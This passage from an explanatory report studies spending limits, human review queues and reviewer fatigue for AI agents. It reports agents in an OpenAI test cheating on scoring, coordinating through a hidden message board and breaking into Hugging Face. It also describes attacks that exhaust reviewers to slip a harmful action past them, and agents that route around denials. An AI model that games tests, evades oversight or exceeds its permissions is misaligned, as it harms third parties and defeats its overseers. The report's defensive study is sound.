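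Suppose one run has q = 0.7, v = $40 and b = $10. Continuing without review is worth $18 on average, and a perfect review raises that to $21, so the reviewer adds $3. A second run has q = 0.5, v = $160 and b = $100. Continuing without review loses $20 on average, so without a reviewer the company should stop, which is worth $0. A perfect review raises that to $30, so the reviewer adds $30.

Delays and reviewer mistakes reduce these gains. The table uses assumed values for both. Waiting for an answer lowers the value of the result by $2 in the first run and $20 in the second, and a fallible reviewer misjudges 10% of runs that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail.

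| Review | Gain in first run | Gain in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect and immediate | $3.00 | $30 |
| Perfect but delayed | $1.60 | $20 |
| Immediate but fallible | $0.60 | $22 |
| Delayed and fallible | −$0.66 | $13 |
| Delayed and fallible, after paying $5 for the review | −$5.66 | $8 |

If the review is immediate, an error rate of 12.5% would cancel the gain in the first run, and a rate of 37.5% would cancel it in the second.

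This rule recommends asking a person only when the chance of success is in a middle range, whereas the basic threshold recommends asking whenever it is low. With v = $40 and b = $10, a perfect $5 review pays for itself only when q is between about 17% and 50%. The company should stop the run below that range and continue it above. Most runs that trip a breaker may be healthy, as in the earlier base-rate example, so one small automatic extension can be better than a review.

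A bad estimate of q can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the company used Gemini's average estimate of 77% when the true chance was 22%. The review would appear to be worth $2.30, less than its $5 cost, so the company would skip it and let the run continue, losing $1.20 on average. A perfect review would actually have been worth $6.60.

A better source for q is the company's own record of similar runs that received more money after reaching the limit. For new coding tasks, *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) predicts an agent's chance of success from features such as the problem description, the existing code and the tests. This method doesn't rely on the agent's opinion of its own work, but a forecast made before a run can't account for what goes wrong during it.

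These calculations assume that the reviewer can only stop the run or let it continue, but a reviewer who can repair the task may add much more value. In the refund example, the checker could not finish until someone repaired its query. If the remaining claims were worth $40, finishing them cost $7, and the repair had a 90% chance of working, asking would be worth $29 before subtracting the cost of the person's time, while stopping would be worth nothing.

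### Trying a stronger model first

A company can try a stronger model before it involves a person. Suppose the stronger model costs $2 per case and a person costs $5. If the model resolves 60% of cases, trying it first costs $2 for every case plus $5 for the 40% of cases that still need a person, an average of $4 instead of $5. Trying the model first saves money when its success rate is higher than its cost divided by the person's, which in this example is 40%. This works only if the company can tell when the stronger model has failed, because mistakes it doesn't detect will never reach the person.

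*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) tests a method for deciding when to switch from a cheap model to a stronger one. The cheap model starts the task while software adds up warning signs such as repeated actions, invalid actions and stalled progress. The software combines this total with an estimate of the stronger model's chance of success, and when the combined score passes a threshold, the stronger model takes over for the rest of the run.

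In a simulation of TACIT-Switch, a method for switching between a cheap model and a stronger one, each step cost 1 unit with the cheap model and 3 with the stronger model. The cheap model alone succeeded in 44.6% of tasks and the stronger one in 84.9%. TACIT-Switch succeeded in 73.5% at an average cost of about 16 units per task, which was 7.4–11.1 percentage points better than three other switching methods. One chose a model before the task began, one decided after a fixed number of steps, and one used the stronger model for single steps.

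The results with real agents were positive but less clear. On 67 data-analysis tasks, TACIT-Switch solved 49 and each of the other methods solved 45. The stronger model alone solved 46, at nearly twice TACIT-Switch's cost. TACIT-Switch's lead over the method that switched after a fixed number of steps could be due to chance. The stronger model alone solved only 68 of 134 simulated household tasks, which means many would still have needed a person or a decision to stop.

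*AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) switches from a small, cheap model to a larger one for the difficult parts of a task, then switches back. At each step, the agent judges whether it is making progress. If it isn't, the larger model takes over for a few steps, or for longer if the trouble continues. On a Chinese web-research test, this approach reached 33.9% accuracy, compared with 18.3% for the small model and 34.6% for the large one, and ran 1.36 times as fast as the large model. That figure measures speed, so the saving in money could be different.

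The agents' progress checks were wrong only about 3% of the time in one system and 7% in another. Judging whether the last step helped may be easier than predicting whether the whole task will succeed. Failed runs relied more on the large model than successful ones, so the extra spending was highest on runs that still failed.

A stronger model adds cost without helping when the obstacle is something it can't change, such as a missing fact that only the customer knows. It may also fail on the same questions as the cheaper model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) reports that the errors of small and large models are correlated. Letting the small model decline a question, instead of always passing it on, reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while the system declined to answer 4.1% more often. The tests used single questions and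 older models, and early abstention made results worse for some pairs of models.

The decision to try a stronger model should be separate from the decision to ask a person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a different threshold for each. When confidence in the small model's answer is low, a larger model tries the question. When the confidence estimate itself is too uncertain, the question goes to a human expert. Fanconi and van der Schaar calibrate the estimates on 100 examples, few enough for many companies to collect.

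When a run has reached its limit, the stronger model's calls also need a budget. The gateway could reserve $2 of the original limit for one attempt to diagnose the fault, just as it reserves money for a handover.

### Fixed and learned triggers

A fixed trigger refers a decision to a person whenever a run meets a stated condition, such as spending $50 or requesting a refund above $100. Its main advantage is that it still works when the agent is confidently wrong. Anyone can read the rule, and a developer can easily test it. The company can also set the amounts based on the cost of a mistake, without estimating how likely the agent is to be right.

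A fixed trigger, such as a dollar limit, treats easy and difficult cases alike. It might escalate a $120 refund with clear evidence but not a doubtful one for $80. A learned trigger can use more information about the case. In Lei and Huang's simulation, combining task features with warning signs from the run gave a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 71.4% for the warning signs alone and 66.6% for the task features alone, at nearly the same cost.

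Software outside the agent can calculate many of those warning signs from the record of the run, without relying on the agent's own assessment. But a learned trigger must be trained on past runs, and it can become unreliable when the company changes its tasks, tools or models. If it fails, it may stop referring decisions to a person without any sign that something is wrong.

It is therefore safest to let a learned trigger escalate to a person earlier than the fixed trigger, but never cancel the fixed one. If the learned trigger is wrong, it either takes up reviewers' attention with unnecessary questions or fails to raise a useful one early, but the run still stops at $50.

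To keep a learned trigger accurate, the company has to know how many of the runs it flags would have succeeded. It can't learn this if reviewers stop every run with a bad score. It could let a small random sample of these runs continue, each with up to $5 more to spend and no irreversible actions allowed. A hundred such trials would cost at most $500 and show how often the trigger stops work that was about to succeed.

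## What happens to reviewers as requests multiply

A rule that compares the $5 cost of a review with the cost of a possible mistake assumes that the reviewer is free when the case arrives. When many runs need a decision, cases queue, and a reviewer who tries to keep up may read each one less carefully.

### How the wait grows

Suppose one reviewer settles cases in the order they arrive. On average, λ cases arrive each hour and the reviewer can settle μ. The simplest queue model assumes that cases arrive independently of one another and that review times vary at random around their average. If λ is less than μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

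1/(μ − λ) hours.

A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case can settle six an hour.

| Cases per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours | 19 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |

An increase from 5 arriving cases an hour to 5.7 adds 14% to the work and more than triples the delay. The reviewer can clear a backlog at one case an hour when 5 arrive, but at only 0.3 an hour when 5.7 arrive, so a backlog that builds up by chance lasts much longer. If six or more arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing.

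Review time adds up quickly if most trips are false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 209 trips in the earlier base-rate example would take nearly 35 hours to review, almost all spent on healthy runs.

The model underestimates delays when cases arrive in bursts. Suppose sixteen separate runs use the same database tool, and it breaks. All sixteen trip within a few minutes. If nothing else trips that day, the average over eight hours is two cases an hour, for which the formula predicts a decision in 15 minutes. But the sixteen cases would wait an average of 85 minutes for a decision, and the last would wait two hours and forty minutes. The model also doesn't account for nights and weekends, when a case may wait until someone comes back to work.

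The queueing model's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer's speed stays the same. Someone with nineteen open cases may start spending five minutes on each instead of ten. With 5.7 cases arriving an hour, that would cut the average time to a decision from 3.3 hours to under ten minutes. A dashboard that tracked only delays would show a large improvement, even if the reviewer had stopped reading the evidence.

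### How often people approve

Much of the published data on how people approve agents' actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Users don't approve everything automatically, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

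Many users avoid approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Eighty involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without making its effect clear. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes one.

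Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn here is the work Claude does from when it starts until it stops.

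Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), rather than to catch danger. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. This kind of oversight also needs somebody at the keyboard, and nobody is there during an overnight run.

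### Experiments with bad requests

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, a model that screens commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them reliable.

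The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic chose which commands counted as dangerous, and it published the result to explain why it was making its classifier the default. The software developer Willison points out that the classifier also let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

A smaller independent experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts may not improve the decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred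 the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic screening | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

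The group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. People who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan's sessions required only about two minutes of attention, too little for much fatigue to build up. People may also have wanted some of the unrequested actions. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment.

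How visible a fault is seems to matter more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that the available checks missed, or visibly failed a check. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but remained highly confident, because their generic checks produced no evidence of the fault.

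A breaker trip is a visible failure, so it may get more attention than another permission prompt in a long series. But reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they can handle. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people supervising several coding agents at once, asked participants how many agents they felt comfortable with. A company that set caseloads by asking its reviewers the same question could easily set them too high.

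### Seven months of code reviews

Open-source projects where people review agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) provide data over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. It compares the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

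Yu and colleagues think habituation is a more likely explanation than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who trusted agents for good reason would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. Comments are a doubtful measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, though, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on.

The other comparisons are a little more informative. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Approval of agents' code also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. If the agents had improved, newcomers should have approved more of their code as well. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, which would raise approvals without a loss of care. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality,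 so they can't rule this out.

The longer delay is consistent with a growing backlog. In the queue model, a small increase in load can more than triple the delay if the reviewer is already busy. However, the study doesn't record workloads, and the measured delay includes all the time before the reviewer opened the request.

### Alarms, rare faults and automation bias

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one.

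People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%.

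These effects probably differ in size for people reviewing tripped runs. A nurse hears alarms throughout a shift while looking after patients, and a volunteer scanning images has only the image to judge from. The reviewer of a tripped run has a written case file and several minutes to consider it.

The conditions that produce these effects do exist for reviewers of circuit breaker trips: most trips are false alarms, real runaways are rare, and the case may come with a recommendation. It would therefore be sensible to show reviewers the spending and the repeated steps before the agent's or the software's recommendation. It also helps if reviewers aren't doing other work at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people who monitored an automated system alongside two other tasks missed many of its failures,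 but did well when monitoring was their only task.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

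Most coding agents, and the refund run in the earlier example, would fall outside both groups. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much either. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that training and instructions can't prevent it. Article 14 sets no limit on the number of cases a reviewer may handle.

### When more oversight is less safe

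If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, each with a risk score. Software referred actions above a chosen score to a reviewer and allowed the rest. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first C cases. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points per case, to a minimum of 20%:

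r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed. With C = 25, the reviewer would judge the 45th case correctly 60% of the time.

| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

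Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The actions were also deliberately hard to classify, which is why so many dangerous ones got through. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest a different curve, in which even a fresh reviewer misses most dangerous commands. Reliability would then have less room to fall as reviewers tire, and the company would gain more from improving each review than from limiting the number of reviews.

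An attacker can deliberately tire a reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that referred 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that referred 26% did not reach that rate until there were about 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks of this kind. With a cost breaker, an attacker might use a poisoned web page to trip the breaker on dozens of runs and hide the harmful one among them.

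### Remedies and what they cost

Grouping helps most with bursts. If the software detects that sixteen runs failed on the same tool, the reviewer can settle them as one case. Even if that case takes half an hour, it replaces two hours and forty minutes of work. However, one wrong decision now affects sixteen runs, and the reviewer may miss a run in the group that has a different fault. The software should therefore group cases by tool and error, not just by when they tripped, and let the reviewer remove a case from the group.

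Ranking cases by stakes changes who waits but adds no capacity. At 5.7 cases an hour, moving the most serious fifth to the front of the queue would get them a decision in about 22 minutes on average, while the others would take a little over four hours. The overall average would still be 3.3 hours. Ranking works best with a rule that ends minor cases if nobody answers in time.

Agents need to request approval less often when they have wider limits for reversible work, such as in a sandbox, where they can change only certain files and reach only approved servers. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, though the company doesn't explain how it measured this. If 30 requests an hour fell by that much, 4.8 would remain. A reviewer who can settle six an hour could then keep up instead of falling further behind,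 and requests would take an average of 50 minutes from arrival to decision.

But someone has to configure the sandbox, and an agent that needs an unapproved server still has to ask for approval. A sandbox also can't undo spending, so the company still pays for wasted calls made inside it.

An automatic classifier handles routine requests without a person. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person. This limit matters because one refusal can lead to several more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request.

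Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This makes sense if the reviewers are careful, but few reviewers in its own experiment were.

Screening also leaves reviewers with the harder cases. Suppose 5.7 cases arrive each hour, half of them easy ones that take four minutes and half hard ones that take sixteen. Screening out all the easy ones cuts the average time to a decision to about 67 minutes. It would fall to 19 minutes if the remaining cases took ten minutes each, the average before screening.

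The quality of the screening can matter more than the quality of the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If 14.5 cases arrived each hour, a case sent for review would wait over three hours on average for the reviewer's decision with the first system and 35 minutes with the second.

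Planted test cases measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which reviewers receive proposals with a serious error and the software blocks the action even if they approve it. Planted cases may also improve detection by making bad cases less rare, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

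Planted test cases take up reviewers' time, however. When five real cases arrive an hour, adding one planted case for every twenty real ones raises the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 80. When 5.7 arrive an hour, the same addition raises the average from 3.3 hours to nearly three days, so a company should reduce an overloaded reviewer's queue before it starts testing. The planted cases also need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

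Of these measures, only a ceiling on requests per reviewer directly prevents overload. Cases above the ceiling can go to a second person. At 5.7 cases an hour, a case takes about 13 minutes on average when two reviewers share a queue, compared with 3.3 hours for one reviewer. At $5 for ten minutes, the second reviewer costs $30 an hour, and each of the two is idle about half the time. A company that can't afford this should leave the extra runs stopped. If it approved them automatically, anyone who could fill the queue could get a run past the breaker.

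Nobody has yet established how many agent requests one person should review in a day. A company could find out by planting faulty requests at different points in the day and comparing how often reviewers catch one that comes fifth with how often they catch one that comes twenty-fifth. Rotating reviewers helps spread the load, and both Yu and colleagues and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggest it, but a newcomer understands the task less well and may need longer per case.

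### Does a high approval rate mean careless reviewers?

Approving nearly everything is the right decision if nearly every request is harmless, and Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer who catches nine of them and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.1%, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. You therefore can't tell from a 97% approval rate whether a reviewer is reading the requests.

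Other evidence suggests that users are less passive than their approvals imply. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Inside Anthropic, users went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so less intervention can accompany better work. But pushing back on a result is easier than spotting a harmful command before it runs, and it comes too late to prevent a payment or a deletion.

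Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time, so their approvals partly reflected habit. It is therefore risky to treat past approvals as permission for future requests, though these accounts don't show how many bad requests got through.

Several kinds of data could separate good agents from careless reviewers:

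- The share of planted bad requests that reviewers catch, together with the share of good requests they wrongly refuse. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one.
- A second, unhurried review of a random sample of approved requests. If the second reviewer would have refused many of them, the first was careless.
- Approval rates when the agent gets worse, for example after a faulty update. A careful reviewer's rate should fall.
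- Results from reviewers who receive different numbers of requests at random, with the same planted cases. This would show how much of the problem is workload and how much was there from the start.

Anthropic's experiment provides the first half of the first item, and its result counts against the reviewers, at least in a test environment. A company can also check what happened to tripped runs after each approval. If reviewers extend the budget for 95% of runs, that rate is justified when nearly all of those runs finish with a useful result, but it is too high when half of them spend the extra money and trip the breaker again.

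## What a spending limit contains and what it does not

Even careful reviewers can only judge the runs that reach them, and a cost breaker escalates a run only when the run spends too much. How well a spending limit contains an agent therefore depends on how much the agent must spend to cause harm.

### Three kinds of harm

Some harms grow with spending. In a loop or a mass retry, the bill is most of the damage. Other harms require some spending, because a long unauthorised project, such as copying a customer database or breaking into another company's systems, takes many calls. A third group requires almost no spending, because an agent can delete a file, send a payment or leak data in one step.

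The table applies two limits to the company that processes refunds. The prices and quantities are invented.

| Fault | Cost of the calls | Damage with no limit | With a $50 limit | With a $5 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats a $0.10 query 100,000 times | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50 | $5 |
| An agent copies 100,000 customer records to an outside server | $1,000 | 100,000 records | 5,000 records | 500 records |
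| An agent deletes the order database | $0.10 | The whole database | The whole database | The whole database |

A lower limit reduces the first two harms but not the third. To prevent the deletion, the limit would have to be below $0.10. Processing one refund claim also costs $0.10, so a limit that low would prevent the run from handling any claims.

If each dollar spent causes at most k dollars of damage, a spending limit of B dollars caps the damage at k·B. For a pure loop, k is 1 because the only damage is the money spent. k is higher when the calls also burden other systems, as when Mandiant's accounting agent disrupted live transactions.

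Some harms happen all at once, after a minimum spend of m. The limit B prevents these only if it is less than m. For example, a $50 limit stops a break-in that takes $200 of calls, provided that no other run can continue the work. Four runs could finish the break-in by passing on the same handover notes that let a stopped run resume useful work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that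 evaluates AI systems. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

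Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator access to parts of those systems.

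The agents did have budgets of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while working out what to do). OpenAI varied these budgets and set some far above what its products allow, to measure the agents' maximum ability. Some agents ran for several days. OpenAI describes no spending limit among its safeguards, alerts or remedies, and reports no case in which the cost of computing slowed the attack.

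METR's account suggests that per-agent budgets can do little to contain a group of agents. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Individual agents ran out of budget or stopped for other reasons, but the project continued.

Budgets also affected which agents took risks. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and recruited them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent that is about to stop anyway has less to lose. A large budget could also encourage risk-taking, since one agent reasoned that it had enough budget to do exploratory work for the group.

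Smaller budgets might still have reduced the number of participants. OpenAI found that models allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. But a lower limit might not have prevented the break-in, because a few agents made the decisive discoveries and the rest could build on them. One agent found the working credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

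Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, rather than a spending limit, because so many stopped together and METR saw no agents discussing a shared time when their budgets would run out.

A limit on the whole test would also have been hard to set. If OpenAI had allowed $50 for each of 20,000 agents, the total limit would have been $1 million. The 700 attackers could have spent $35,000, only 3.5% of that total, without any of them exceeding $50.

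The damage also far exceeded the cost of running the agents. According to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate, which outside experts valued at $4–15 million. That estimate excludes any costs to Hugging Face from the break-in.

### Spending as a warning sign

Unusual spending might reveal a problem even when a harmful act costs too little for a limit to prevent it. A sudden rise can point to a loop, a stolen key or an agent doing work nobody assigned. The type of spending can be more informative than the total. If a writing agent spends most of its money on database queries, someone should find out why, even if the run is cheap.

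The cost of a harmful run can also fall within the normal range. In the earlier example of research runs, half cost less than $4 and about 2% cost more than $35. A $4 run that also copied 3,000 customer records at $0.01 each would cost $34, which is unusual but not rare among legitimate runs. If the agent instead copied 100 records in each of thirty runs, each run would cost only $1 more. Deleting the database would add $0.10 to a $4 run.

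The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for monitoring agents' resource use. On July 4, in an earlier round of the same test, agents sent so much traffic to the package server that it stopped working. Engineers investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on July 7. A meter that counts only bills from model providers would have missed this traffic because it went to the company's own server. It would be useful to count requests to each service as well as cost.

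Other alerts had nothing to do with volume. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On July 19, six days after the break-in ended, unusual requests involving access rights triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the incident.

A warning also has to lead to the right decision. After the June alert, staff traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

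Cost would have been an especially weak signal in this test because OpenAI expected the test to be expensive. It would also have been a weak signal in the investigation, where METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of model calls in six days, mostly to have agents read very long records. An alarm based on cost alone could easily have flagged this legitimate work.

OpenAI has more confidence in software that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says it is devoting significantly more to it.

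In many companies, nobody is well placed to connect the bill with the agents' behaviour. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint, who says that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. Forcepoint sells security products, but a company can easily check for this gap itself by asking who receives its spending alerts and whether that person can open the record of a run.

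### Two ways to attack a budget

An attacker can run up a victim's bill, for example by using a stolen key for the attacker's own work or by planting content that causes an agent to make more and more calls, as in Forcepoint's simulation. A spending limit caps the damage from this attack, but it also lets an attacker stop useful agents by using up the budget until the breaker trips.

Suppose the refund company lets customers start agents through its website. With a limit of $50 per run, someone who starts 1,000 runs could still cost the company $50,000. A daily limit of $400 for the whole service caps the loss, but eight runs can use it up, and then nobody else gets any service that day.

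A daily limit for each customer makes it harder for an attacker to stop the whole service. If the service has a limit of D and each customer a limit of u, the attacker needs about D/u accounts. The company can also reserve part of the money for essential work, so that ordinary accounts can't spend it. The table shows how these choices interact.

| Daily limits | Most the company can lose in a day | Accounts needed to use up the open budget | Left for essential work |
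|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for the service | $400 | 1 | $0 |
| $400 for the service, $20 per customer | $400 | 20 | $0 |
| The same, with $150 reserved | $400 | 13 | $150 |
| The same, with $5 per customer | $400 | 50 | $150 |

The reserve protects essential work but makes the rest of the service easier to stop, because only $250 remains open to everyone. Lowering each customer's limit to $5 makes it harder to stop again, but also blocks honest customers whose tasks cost more than that. On a quiet day, the reserved $150 may also go unused while the company turns ordinary customers away.

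These numbers hold only if accounts are hard to get. If someone can open fifty in a minute, a limit per customer does little to contain total spending, so a company might give new accounts a very small budget and raise it after a payment or a period of normal use.

If a thief steals a customer's key, the spending limit protects the company from a large bill, but the customer loses access once the thief has used up the allowance. TechRadar reports that Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for keys, users and teams. If a customer has a different key for each application, a theft stops only one application, and the company can cancel the stolen key without affecting the others.

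The second attack can also happen inside a single run, when a doctored web page keeps one agent busy. Guaranteeing each of the other agents a share of the budget limits the damage, as it does when an agent gets stuck in a loop by accident.

### Containing faulty data with Airlock

Wrong information can also spread through a system at normal cost. If a planner misreads a calendar and five agents act on the mistake, each call costs the usual amount, so the breaker does not trip. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that contains such faults by tracing which agents have received the faulty data.

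Airlock works in four steps:

1. A program on each computer passes on every message, result and outside action and keeps a record of them. The agents hold no credentials of their own for devices or for the messaging system.
2. A central controller uses these records to build a graph of which task read which data.
3. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller marks every task that read it, then every task that read later output from those tasks, and so on.
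4. The controller blocks paths from the marked tasks to protected actions, such as commands to devices.

The controller can block those paths in two ways. A full quarantine pauses every marked task and holds its output. In an "optimised cut", the controller looks for the set of switches that blocks every path while stopping as little healthy work as possible. A switch might pause a task, hold one message or remove a single permission. Suppose pausing an assistant would stop healthy work worth 10 units, while removing its permission to control a lamp would stop healthy work worth 0.5 units. If either would block the faulty commands, the controller removes the permission.

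A switch also has to work in time. By default, the controller allows 400 milliseconds for a command to take effect and 50 more for planning, so it counts a switch only if the action it must block is at least 450 milliseconds away. While the controller is collecting records, it can block more than it needs to. It lifts the temporary blocks only after every computer involved has confirmed its switches and the records show no open path.

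#### What the tests found

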